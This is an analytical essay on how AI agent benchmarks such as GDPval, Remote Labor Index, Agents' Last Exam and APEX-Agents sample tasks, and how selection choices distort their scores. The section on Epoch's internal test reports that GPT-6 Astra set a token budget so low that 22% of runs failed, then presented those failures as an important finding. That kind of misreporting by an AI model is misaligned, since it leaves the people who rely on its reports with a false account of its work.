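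Agents also do all their work on computers, so GPT-5 may sometimes have mislabelled other kinds of work as computing work. As many as 84% of the sampled tasks could have a computing label, depending on how often GPT-5 gave one task several labels from the same family.

Even within one occupation, a high score can be based on a small part of the job. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a score of 0.88 for economists from 114 benchmark items, but these items cover only two of the ten work activities it identifies as relevant to economists.

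The skill percentages for individual benchmarks are not fully comparable either. Nearly all are multiples of 1/41, but those for TravelPlanner, DeepPlanning and Behavioral-1K are 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2% (4/9, 3/9 and 2/9). The researchers seem to have used the nine broader categories for these three.

### Whose tasks get counted

Wang and colleagues sampled tasks to find categories, so their sample is poorly suited to estimating proportions. Of the 25 benchmarks with more than 300 tasks, 22 contributed exactly 300 to the sample. ColBench contributed 860, almost four times as many as GDPval. The 45% share for computing therefore partly reflects how many tasks the researchers took from each benchmark.

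Using every task would have made this worse, because ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop contain 68% of the 72,342 tasks. A simple alternative would be to calculate the proportions within each benchmark and average them across the 43, so that each benchmark counts equally.

The sampling can also miss rare work. If one in 500 tasks in a large benchmark is legal work, a random sample of 300 has about a 55% chance of including none. The researchers tested their stopping rule by shuffling the sampled tasks 500 times, and the results were stable, but this test can't detect kinds of work that the sample missed.

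### Importance is not time

The audit estimates how much employment depends on each skill by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by O*NET's rating of the skill's importance to that occupation. Suppose the accounts clerk's ratings are 4 for getting information, 4 for working with computers and 3 for communicating with supervisors. If these were the only skills, communicating with supervisors would account for 3/11, or 27%, of the clerk's employment, even if it took just one hour a week.

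This method spreads employment quite evenly across the 41 skills, which would each have 2.4% if the shares were equal. Wang and colleagues give working with computers 2.4% and getting information 3.1%, so both are close to average. The paper describes the two together as less than 5% of employment, although its own figures add up to 5.5%. These shares don't measure how many workers use a computer or look things up. The benchmarks do concentrate on two of the 41 skills, but the employment figures add little to that finding.

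The digital percentages depend on another language model, Claude, which labelled each O*NET task as either digital or physical. Much of a manager's work fits neither label, such as persuading a colleague to stay or settling a dispute between departments. Claude had no third option and may well have labelled such tasks digital because they involve no manual labour. The manual checks covered GPT-5's mappings but not Claude's labels. Management is surely underrepresented in benchmarks, but the 88% figure probably overstates how much of it an agent could do from a computer.

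### Audits since March

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* fixes two of these problems by setting a minimum number of tasks and weighting by time. Mercor sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps. Mercor selected 29 public or in-house agent benchmarks that current models had not yet mastered, and used a language model to match their tasks to O*NET tasks. An O*NET task counts as covered only if at least five benchmark tasks match it.

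By this stricter standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 O*NET tasks, or 4.9%. These tasks belong to 208 of the 923 occupations, which average between four and five covered tasks each; a typical occupation has 20 tasks. Using the time estimates by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Mercor calculates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

The 90% figure is provisional. Mercor left out benchmarks that models already do well on, limited the number from each job family, and acknowledges that any incomplete list will make coverage look too low. The time estimates are also rough. But even if the figure is off by a good deal, most working hours would still lack coverage.

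Mercor's map also suggests that Wang and colleagues' picture of legal work is out of date, or at least too simple. Five of seven legal occupations have some coverage, compared with 21 of 56 in management and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The benchmarks cover many of the tasks AI could speed up for lawyers, but hardly any for legal secretaries or court clerks. New benchmarks keep appearing in well-paid fields. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) lists BankerToolBench for investment banking and Harvey LAB for law, neither of which is in the March audit.

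A different kind of audit also found a shortage of interpersonal work. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to read the papers behind 522 prominent AI benchmarks, including many that don't test agents. Only 118 (23%) are described as including any of six features of work in organisations, such as needing someone's approval or depending on other people's work, and just four require knowledge that colleagues hold.

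This may be changing, since only one of the 49 benchmarks from before 2023 is described as having any of these features, compared with 33% of those from 2026. Barres and colleagues also looked at 523 conference benchmarks about organisations or games, and 77% are described as having at least one of the features. So researchers have built many tests that involve other actors, but few of them are among the benchmarks that AI companies report and leaderboards track. However, a paper can omit features that its tasks contain, or claim features that its tasks barely use.

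### Why so much software?

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience. A benchmark maker can describe a programming task in a few lines and check the answer by running the code. To test a sorting program, the evaluator gives it a few thousand lists and checks that each comes back in order. A hiring decision is harder to evaluate, because it may take a year to judge and even then nobody knows how the other candidate would have done.

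The same difference affects training. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report on people who train AI, models could learn programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether code works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed marking criteria.

This makes the imbalance more serious for anyone estimating what agents can do across the economy. If work that is easy to mark is also easier to test and train on, agents will tend to be better at the work in benchmarks than at the work left out.

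Economic value also seems to influence which occupations benchmarks cover. Among tasks that AI could speed up, Mercor found more coverage in occupations with larger total pay. Wang and colleagues, however, concluded that economic value does little to guide benchmark makers. Both findings could hold if makers choose software because it is easy to check, then choose among other fields by market size. Mercor's limit on each job family would make the effect of market size easier to see.

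One defence of the imbalance is that benchmarks reflect how people use agents now. The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that agents made through the company's public API, which developers use to build on its models. These users are a sensible target population for a company improving a coding product, but a poor one for forecasting, because people use agents most where agents already work well. People do try agents for other kinds of work, though. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) found that instruction files for agents on the code-sharing site GitHub span nearly the full range of occupations, although most come from technically sophisticated early adopters.

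A more ambitious defence is that coding ability carries over to other work. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* calls software engineering "an incubator" for other uses of agents. Wang and colleagues accept that software can speed up work in many fields, since an agent that can write a program can use one to reconcile accounts. Ruan and colleagues found that a single dimension accounts for most of the differences in language models' scores, which also makes some carry-over plausible.

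Agents have improved outside software. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) had 12 junior accountants attempt simplified versions of Mercor's accounting tasks. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. GPT-4o, released in mid-2024, scored close to zero on the same tasks.

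These results show that progress hasn't been confined to programming, but they can't show that training on code caused the improvement. Over the same period, AI companies were also buying training material from professionals in other fields, so the models may have learned accounting directly from that material.

Leaderboards don't settle the question either. Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on software engineering, at 67.6% ± 5.9%, while Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranks Gemini 4 Argon first on an extended version of GDPval. Even if one model led both, its developer might have trained it well on everything. A better test would be to take two copies of the same model, give one extra training on code, and compare how well they do legal and office work.

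## How does GDPval choose its tasks, and what do its scores represent?

OpenAI used economic statistics to decide what GDPval covers, whereas most benchmark makers start from work that is easy to grade. It chose large sectors of the US economy, then the occupations with the largest total pay in each, and hired experienced people from those occupations to write 1,320 tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) lists "representative breadth" among the benchmark's advantages. However, the clear rule for choosing occupations doesn't extend to the tasks within them, and every occupation counts equally in the result.

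### From GDP to 44 occupations

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each produced more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024 and together produced about 76%. It assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, and multiplied employment by average pay to get the occupation's total wages. It then chose the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. Retail supplied only four, presumably because most shop work didn't count as predominantly digital, so there are 44 occupations in total.

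Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, a little over a quarter of all US wages. The table shows how GDP, those wages and the tasks divide among the nine sectors.

| Sector | Share of US GDP | Share of the 44 occupations' wages | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | 2% | 11% |
| Government | 11.3% | 4% | 11% |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | 7% | 11% |
| Professional services | 8.1% | 25% | 11% |
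| Health care | 7.6% | 20% | 11% |
| Finance | 7.4% | 14% | 11% |
| Retail | 6.3% | 19% | 9% |
| Wholesale | 5.8% | 9% | 11% |
| Information | 5.4% | 1% | 11% |

GDPval uses GDP only to select sectors. Real estate has the largest share of GDP, but much of that is rent, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. The five real estate occupations earn 2% of the wages across GDPval's occupations but get as many tasks as the five in professional services, which earn 25%.

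The differences between individual occupations are even larger. General and operations managers earn a total of $477 billion a year and concierges earn $1.8 billion, yet each occupation has 30 tasks. If an agent won 40% of its comparisons on the managers' tasks and 80% on the concierges', the plain average would be 60%, while the average weighted by total wages would be 40%.

Taking five occupations per sector also excludes some large ones. Bookkeeping clerks, the occupation of the accounts clerk in the earlier examples, together earn roughly $80 billion a year, more than 32 of the 44 chosen occupations, which include private detectives at $2.4 billion. Bookkeeping clerks are probably missing because they fall under professional services, where project management specialists ranked fifth with $109 billion.

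Assigning each occupation to one sector also narrows the tasks. OpenAI assigned general managers to retail because more of them work there than in any other sector, and it required task writers to have experience in both the occupation and the sector. The managers' tasks should therefore come from people who know retail, although the $477 billion includes managers of hospitals, factories and software firms.

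An occupation can also have a large wage bill because it employs many people, so not all of these occupations are well paid. The list includes customer service representatives and rental clerks as well as lawyers and financial managers.

### What the O*NET formula decides

To find out which occupations were predominantly digital, OpenAI had GPT-4o label each of their O*NET tasks as 1 for "digital/knowledge work" or 0 for manual work. It then weighted the tasks by their O*NET ratings:

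task score = (frequency / 7 + importance / 5 + relevance / 100) / 3

task weight = task score / sum of the scores of all the occupation's tasks

digital share = sum of the weights of the tasks labelled 1

An occupation qualified if its digital share was above 60%.

The formula treats O*NET's seven frequency codes as if they were quantities. A task that every worker does hourly and rates as extremely important scores 1. A task that people do once a year, with an importance of 3 and a relevance of 67%, scores 0.47. The hourly task counts about twice as much, although workers do it about 2,000 times as often. *GDPVAL*, the fuller conference version of the paper by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, acknowledges that the codes are categories and uses them as a rough proxy for how central a task is.

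In practice, the weights are so nearly equal that they barely change the result. For counter and rental clerks, GPT-4o labelled 10 of the 16 tasks in O*NET as digital, which is 62.5% unweighted and 63.9% weighted.

GPT-4o's labels matter much more. It labelled advising customers on the use and care of merchandise as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual. If it had labelled the advice as manual too, the clerks' digital share would have been 57% and they would have dropped out of the benchmark. Registered nurses had a digital share of 81% and police supervisors 76%, so "digital" covers a lot of work that people do face to face.

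The paper describes no other use for these weights. They don't determine which tasks the experts write, since each occupation gets the same number of tasks, and they don't enter into the average results. GDPval scores are therefore not weighted by frequency or importance, despite the formula in the appendix. O*NET had no ratings for software developers, project management specialists and financial analysts, so OpenAI gave their tasks equal weight even in the digital test.

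### Experts writing from their own work

GDPval's experts each turned pieces of their own past work into tasks, so the sampling frame is effectively the work they have done in their careers. OpenAI required experts to have at least four years in the occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility. It accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and those accepted had an average of 14 years of experience. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable such as a report or spreadsheet.

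OpenAI mapped the tasks to O*NET statements to encourage broad coverage, but the paper reports no quotas for particular statements and no survey of how people in each occupation spend their time. Experts who choose examples from memory will probably favour memorable work or work they were proud of. For the same reason, Flanagan's critical incidents are also a weak guide to how common each kind of work is.

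GDPval's screening also favored longer, more complex tasks. An OpenAI model flagged submissions that weren't mainly computer work, had no files attached, or looked too simple, such as five minutes' work. Experts could overrule the model, and human reviewers then checked each task at least three times. The median task takes an expert four hours. Some take only 15 minutes, but a benchmark like this has little room for 12-minute reminder letters or quick answers to a colleague, which take up much of many office jobs.

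In one of OpenAI's example tasks, from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' poster *GDPval* (2026), a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated manual that explains to colleagues how to enter reservations for the club's guest accommodation. The assignment is believable, and somebody at the club surely did it once, but concierges presumably spend far more of their time making reservations and talking to guests.

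The task writers' seniority may also affect the mix of tasks. GDPval's experts have been promoted and have managed people, unlike the newly licensed nurses in the nursing board's survey, so their past work may have involved more planning and presenting than the average job in their occupation.

### Realistic tasks, thin coverage

OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation, as the "gold subset", and its reported scores come from these tasks. They involve 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities (63%), which is the basis for the paper's statement that GDPval covers a majority of activities. They involve 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists for the 44 occupations (14%), or an average of fewer than five out of about 33 per occupation.

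Those figures measure only breadth, since one benchmark task is enough for an O*NET task to count as covered. The full set must cover at least as much, and probably much more.

Experts rated the public tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness and 4.47 for overall quality. They also judged 89% of the tasks well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as real work instructions. These ratings are good evidence that the tasks resemble real work, and few benchmarks have comparable evidence.

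But the experts rated each task by itself. Suppose OpenAI had included accounts clerks, and all five public tasks were reminder letters. Each letter could deserve a 5 for representativeness, because clerks do write such letters, but the set would cover only four hours of the clerk's 40-hour week. To represent the week by time, four of the five tasks would have to be about tracing discrepancies, and the experts couldn't tell that these were missing by rating individual letters.

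### How the grading works

GDPval has no answer key because tasks such as writing a sales forecast can be done well in many ways. Instead, experts in the relevant occupation see the request and reference files, then rank unlabelled deliverables from models and a human expert. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. In the original test, each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

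The grading is only partly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style of the outputs. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

To measure how far graders agree, OpenAI scores each verdict as 1 if the model wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human wins, then calculates

agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

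and averages this over pairs of graders. Human graders agreed 71% of the time by this measure. Two people who chose winners by tossing coins would reach 50%, so the experts share some standards but often differ about which deliverable is better. Random disagreement partly averages out over many comparisons. A shared taste for attractive formatting doesn't, and Claude's early lead on GDPval came particularly from its layouts and slides.

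OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, which is close to how often the experts agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less often on output from OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models rate their own output more highly. OpenAI still recommends human graders.

GDPval's win rate measures how often graders prefer a model's deliverable to a human expert's, not how often the model completes the task successfully. When OpenAI asked other experts to review deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated the work acceptable but worse than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. A model can also win with unusable work if the human's deliverable is worse.

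### Scores since September 2025

When OpenAI released GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 performed best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025, counting ties. In a poster for a 2026 conference, Patwardhan and colleagues report roughly 74% for the top model, also counting ties.

When ties count in the model's favour, parity is higher than the 50% given in the poster. If graders called a fifth of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, a model that matched the expert would score 60%. A score of 74% would be above parity unless nearly half the comparisons were ties, so the best models had very probably overtaken the experts on these tasks by then.

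Newer results come mostly from GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It uses the same 220 public tasks but compares models with one another instead of with people. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts each task once, with tools for running code and browsing the web. Three AI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5) take turns as judge. The company converts the wins, losses and ties into Elo ratings, which were first used in chess. The gap between two ratings indicates how often the higher-rated model should win.

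| Model | Rating in late November 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1730 | ±18 |

These figures are from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The top three models are too close to rank. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 should beat Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, about 69% of the time, so today's best models would very likely score well above 74% against the original human experts.

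The ratings don't provide that number, however. In June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis set its scale so that human experts' work corresponded to about 1000. The current version instead fixes a DeepSeek model at 1600, which isn't enough to convert a rating of 1866 into a win rate against people. Ratings from different versions can't be compared either. Claude Opus 4.8's rating of 1890 in early June, before Artificial Analysis changed the scale, doesn't mean it is better than Claude Opus 5.5.

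AI judges may also share preferences that human experts don't have, and a panel of three only partly corrects for this. The tasks and reference files have been public for over a year, so developers could have trained on them.

GDPval is less prominent than it was. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September 2026 model, omits GDPval from its table of professional results. Artificial Analysis used to include GDPval-AA in its overall index and now reports it separately. The index's largest test of knowledge work is now AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks from four simulated multi-week projects, each with thousands of files. OpenAI said in the original GDPval paper that it planned versions with more occupations, more interaction and more realistic context.

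### What a GDPval score describes

A GDPval score of 74% means experts liked the model's deliverable at least as much as a human expert's in about three quarters of comparisons, averaged over equal numbers of tasks from 44 occupations. Each task is a self-contained assignment that ends in a digital file. The score doesn't mean that AI can do 74% of the work in those occupations, or the work that earns 74% of their wages.

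OpenAI discloses most of what GDPval leaves out. The benchmark excludes manual work and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication between people. The model gets one attempt and the full context in the request, whereas people at work often have to find out what the problem is. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened the requests. The exclusions would remove the accounts clerk's phone call to the bank and search through the firm's own accounting system, which may be most of what makes a discrepancy hard to trace.

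OpenAI calls the GDPval dataset a "limited, initial cut" of knowledge work and warns that people could misuse the results to make premature claims about job replacement. VentureBeat nevertheless introduced GDPval-AA as a benchmark "testing whether AI can do your job".

Equal weighting may also inflate the models' scores. Each public task counts the same, although their values, based on the hours they take and the occupation's median wage, range from $13 to $4,114. In the original results, models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as the tasks got longer, so weighting by hours would probably have lowered their scores.

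OpenAI has published total wages and results for each occupation, so readers can at least reweight the occupations by total wages. General and operations managers would then make up 16% of the score, and in the public set that 16% would depend on five tasks.

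## How do other workplace benchmarks choose their tasks?

GDPval's experts chose its tasks from their own careers, so nobody knows how common each kind of task is. Other benchmarks take their tasks from freelance marketplaces, the routine work of a single office, or O*NET's task statements. Each source leaves out different kinds of work, which is partly why the same model can score above 70% on one workplace benchmark and 12% or less on another.

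### Freelance projects with a price

*Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, starts with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. It excludes 21 of them. Some involve physical work, such as local photography, and others, such as search-engine optimisation, produce results that nobody can judge straight away. It also excludes back-end programming, because graders couldn't easily check it in a web browser.

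The researchers then advertised for freelancers in each of the remaining 43 categories and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 per project. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers and rejected many of them, including ones that required dealing with other people or produced files that graders couldn't open. They added a few dozen projects from outside Upwork. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development and data analysis.

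For each project, the person who did the work provided a brief, the input files, the finished product, the hours it took and the price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000. Graders compare the agent's work with the human's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

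When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, the top rate was 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes that result to Claude Fable 5 and lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so agents can probably complete more of these projects now.

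The graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. This early figure is weak evidence of careful judgement because nearly every project failed at the benchmark's launch. Two graders who each failed 97.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

Because the projects have real prices, the researchers can count the dollars an agent would have earned as well as the projects it completed. The whole set is worth about $144,000. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most 120 × $200 = $24,000, or 17% of the money. The researchers also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost falls when each project goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, that can complete it. If an AI completes a $200 project for $5 but fails a $1,000 one, the cost of the pair falls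 from $1,200 to $1,005, or by 16%.

The 240 projects have clear gaps as a sample of Upwork's business. One advertisement per category doesn't reflect how much clients buy in each, and freelancers chose which past projects to sell. The researchers say their filtering only "slightly shifted" the mix. Completion times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs, but 41 of the 64 categories have no projects. Back-end programming is probably among the work agents do best, so leaving it out may make the measured automation rate lower than the rate for the whole marketplace. Leaving out projects that involve conversation probably raises the measured rate.

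Scale AI says it chose freelance work because each project has a clear brief, a price and a deliverable. This makes scoring easier, but it also means that the client has already worked out what they want, written it down and decided that a stranger could do it. The accounts clerk's employer could easily post a job to redesign the firm's invoices. Hiring a freelancer to find out why the bank balance is wrong would be harder, because the firm would have to hand over its books and keep answering questions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expected progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but judged the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can fully automate digital professions.

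Upwork's benchmark draws its tasks from the marketplace's records instead of samples that freelancers agree to sell. In *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, Terzolo, Yi and colleagues kept fixed-price jobs that had a single milestone and ended in work the client accepted. An AI "qualification agent" judged which of these were feasible, and people then checked a smaller set that contains no personal information. The tasks span nine categories and 572 types, with average payouts between $35 and $250.

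A marketplace's records are a far better sampling frame than most benchmark makers have. They show how many jobs of each type clients paid for, so Upwork could weight the results to match the mix of jobs on its platform. The filters reduce that advantage. They keep only single-milestone jobs, which are the simplest to hand over, and the requirement that the client accepted the work excludes jobs where the client and freelancer disagreed about what the client wanted. The qualification agent may also drop the jobs that are hardest for AI to understand. The first results cover only small, well-specified writing jobs and none of the other eight categories.

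### Experts' biggest projects

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) aimed to cover every field of computer-based professional work. They used GPT-4o mini to screen O*NET's entries for 1,016 occupations and select those where experts use a computer to produce something that others can check. They then merged related entries, which left 117 occupations. They sorted the work into 51 types and added four for new fields that the federal classification doesn't yet cover, for a total of 55 "sub-industries".

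More than 250 experts contributed, mostly by submitting past projects that had taken them days or weeks. The collection had 1,490 tasks in June 2026, of which 323 still needed final checks and about 150 were public.

Sun and colleagues report that their benchmark covers all 55 sub-industries, compared with 16 for GDPval and 14 for the Remote Labor Index. But they drew up the list of 55 themselves, and they count a sub-industry as covered if it has a single task. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a page by Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, lists 122 public tasks in the current version, including 26 in the physical and life sciences and two in law. Scientists make up only about 1% of US workers. Office support accounts for 12% of US jobs but has no industry group of its own.

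The mix of fields matters because agents do much better in some than in others. In the June results, two leading models scored between about 55% and 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, counting partial credit, but below 25% in education.

Sun and colleagues also require a project to be long and easy to check. They would reject applying a colour filter in DaVinci, a video-editing program, because it is a single step. They would accept moving a running cheetah into another video, which takes tracking, cutting out, compositing and colour matching. They would reject designing a role-playing game because nobody could mark it objectively, but accept rebuilding an existing game because software can compare the copy with the original. Both rules are sensible for a test, but they change which work gets tested. Game studios pay mostly for new games, and video editors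 probably spend more time applying colour filters than moving animals between videos.

The score therefore measures performance on long, specialised projects with checkable results. In June 2026, the best combination of model and software, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, fully completed 24% of the public tasks. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 47.5% on version 1.1 of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%.

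Part of that rise may come from version 1.1's different set of tasks rather than from better models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the first version and 43.4% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra went from 34.2% to 42.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at about 30%.

### How selecting for difficulty distorts a score

Sun and colleagues sorted their public tasks into three tiers. The "Near-Term" tier has tasks that leading agents could already partly complete. "Full-Spectrum" has at least one task from each sub-industry. "Last-Exam" has the hardest tasks, on which most agents had a pass rate of zero. The researchers emphasise that the average pass rate on that tier was below 1%, but this is largely because they chose tasks that most agents had failed. On the first version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 now passes 53.7% of the Near-Term tasks, 32.7% of the Full-Spectrum tasks and 15.8% of the Last-Exam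 tasks.

To see how this kind of selection affects a score, suppose an office has 100 tasks and an agent can do 60 of them. A benchmark maker who wants a demanding test keeps all 40 tasks the agent fails but only 10 of the 60 it can do. Later, a better agent can do everything the first one could, plus half of the 40 tasks the first one failed.

| | Office's 100 tasks | Benchmark's 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
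| First agent | 60 (60%) | 10 (20%) |
| Better agent | 80 (80%) | 30 (60%) |

The benchmark understates what both agents can do and makes the progress between them look twice as large as it is. This may be one reason scores on difficult benchmarks can rise from near zero to near the maximum while employers notice much less change.

The size of the error follows from a general formula:

expected score ≈ mean(*p*) + cov(*p*, *s*) / mean(*s*)

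Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on each task in the target population, and *s* is the chance that the task gets into the benchmark. Their covariance, cov(*p*, *s*), is negative when benchmark makers favour tasks that agents fail. In the example it is −0.2 and the mean of *s* is 0.5, so the expected score is 60% − 40% = 20%. If selection is unrelated to difficulty, the covariance is zero and the score is right on average.

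Benchmark makers can undo the distortion if they record what they leave out. Each of the 10 easier tasks in the example represents six, so counting each one six times gives (10 × 6) / (10 × 6 + 40) = 60%. This fails if they drop every task that agents can do, because no tasks remain to represent the easy part of the job.

Luck can also make an agent appear to improve. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each task will fail about 40 of 100 tasks on its first attempt. If the benchmark consists of those 40 tasks, the same agent will pass about 24 of them on its next attempt, and its score will rise from 0% to 60% even though the agent hasn't improved.

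Difficult tasks are still useful, since a test that every model passes can't show which model is better. But a score on difficult tasks doesn't measure the share of real work a model can do. GDPval also screened out tasks that looked too simple, so the problem isn't limited to benchmarks called exams.

### One employer's own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested agents on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged their work by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, each meeting an average of 65% of the marking criteria.

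This doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of these tasks if a person had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

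Even this benchmark selects for difficulty to some extent. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Including chart-making with full marks, alongside the five categories of task in the results, would have raised the average from 65% to about 71%. If a benchmark drops each task once agents master it, the average could stay at 65% for years while agents take over most office work.

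Epoch's work is a tiny target population, but it is the right one for Epoch. An employer can list what its staff do, ask them how long each task takes, and judge the results by its own standards. An outside benchmark maker would struggle to do any of this. The clerk's employer could run the same kind of test with a month's letters, reports and discrepancies, though the results would be of little use to a hospital.

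*TheAgentCompany* (2024) tests agents on work at a simulated software company with several kinds of staff. It chose this setting by using O*NET to find occupations with many workers and excluding those with a lot of physical work, such as registered nurses. Although national statistics informed the choice, the score measures only work at that simulated company. OpenAI also used O*NET for GDPval but kept registered nurses, so the two teams disagreed about whether nursing belongs in a benchmark of computer work.

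### Asking professionals how they spend their time

Mercor's *APEX-Agents* (2026) comes closest to the practice surveys behind licensing exams. The researchers asked 92 lawyers, 77 management consultants and 58 financial and investment analysts from Mercor's own talent marketplace how they divide their time. These 227 professionals had an average of 10.8 years of experience. The researchers sorted the respondents' core activities into 18 categories and shared the results with the task writers.

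Core activities took up 47% of these professionals' time. The rest went to meetings, other communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads Mercor's leaderboard in late 2026 with 75.5%. Even if the benchmark matched the core activities perfectly, that score would correspond to about 35% of working time (75.5% of 47%).

The match is probably imperfect, because the survey guided the task writers but may not have determined how many tasks each activity got. Lawyers and bankers who sign up to a marketplace for AI training work may also have different jobs from those who don't. Still, most benchmark makers don't ask workers how they spend their time, and a survey of this size is cheap compared with writing and marking the tasks.

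### Exams generated from O*NET

O*NET offers a ready-made list of tasks, and a language model can turn the entries into exams at little cost. *Self-building benchmarks* (Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) started with all 2,058 core tasks from 123 occupations in management, computing, and business and finance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the materials and tools that a practical exam for each task would need. Only 149 tasks (7%) met the researchers' requirement that a model be able to take the exam using only text, without tools.

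For each of these tasks, a language model wrote an overview of the exam, instructions, invented materials such as a small dataset, a required answer format, an answer key, and a program to mark the answers. It also checked that the exam made sense and didn't refer to missing images or websites. If the answer key itself scored below 99%, the model rewrote the key and the marking program, and the researchers discarded the exam if repeated rewrites didn't fix the problem.

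The best models had median scores between 65% and 79%. The average was 40.5% for models released in 2024 and 66% for those released in 2025. Even the newest of these models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now far behind the frontier.

Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler criticise earlier workplace benchmarks for not matching official task lists, citing TheAgentCompany, whose tasks don't correspond directly to O*NET's. Their own method shows which tasks were excluded and why, but their results cover only the 7% that remained. Many of the other 93% were presumably excluded because of the ban on tools, which makes little sense for today's agents. Allowing a spreadsheet and a browser would make many of them eligible again.

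A more basic problem is that the model both invents and tests each task instance. The prompt specifies materials with "predictable outcomes", which makes automatic marking possible. But a real discrepancy in the clerk's books takes hours to resolve because nobody can predict its cause.

### Sixteen tasks for 287 occupations

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tried to cover many occupations with few tasks by testing skills they share. They selected 2,131 computer-based O*NET tasks from 287 occupations and identified five common skills: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They then chose 16 tasks that use these skills, including checking attendance records and designing a company's landing page. They took some from TheAgentCompany, which is set in a software company, and wrote others because that setting offered too little writing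 and design.

The researchers estimate that the 16 tasks represent all 287 occupations and 71.9% of their daily work activities. That percentage is the share of O*NET tasks that involve at least one of the five skills, not of working hours. By this method, checking an attendance sheet could also represent the clerk's work on discrepancies, because both tasks involve data analysis. This assumes that an agent that can do one task can do others that use the same skill, which is a safer assumption for people than for agents.

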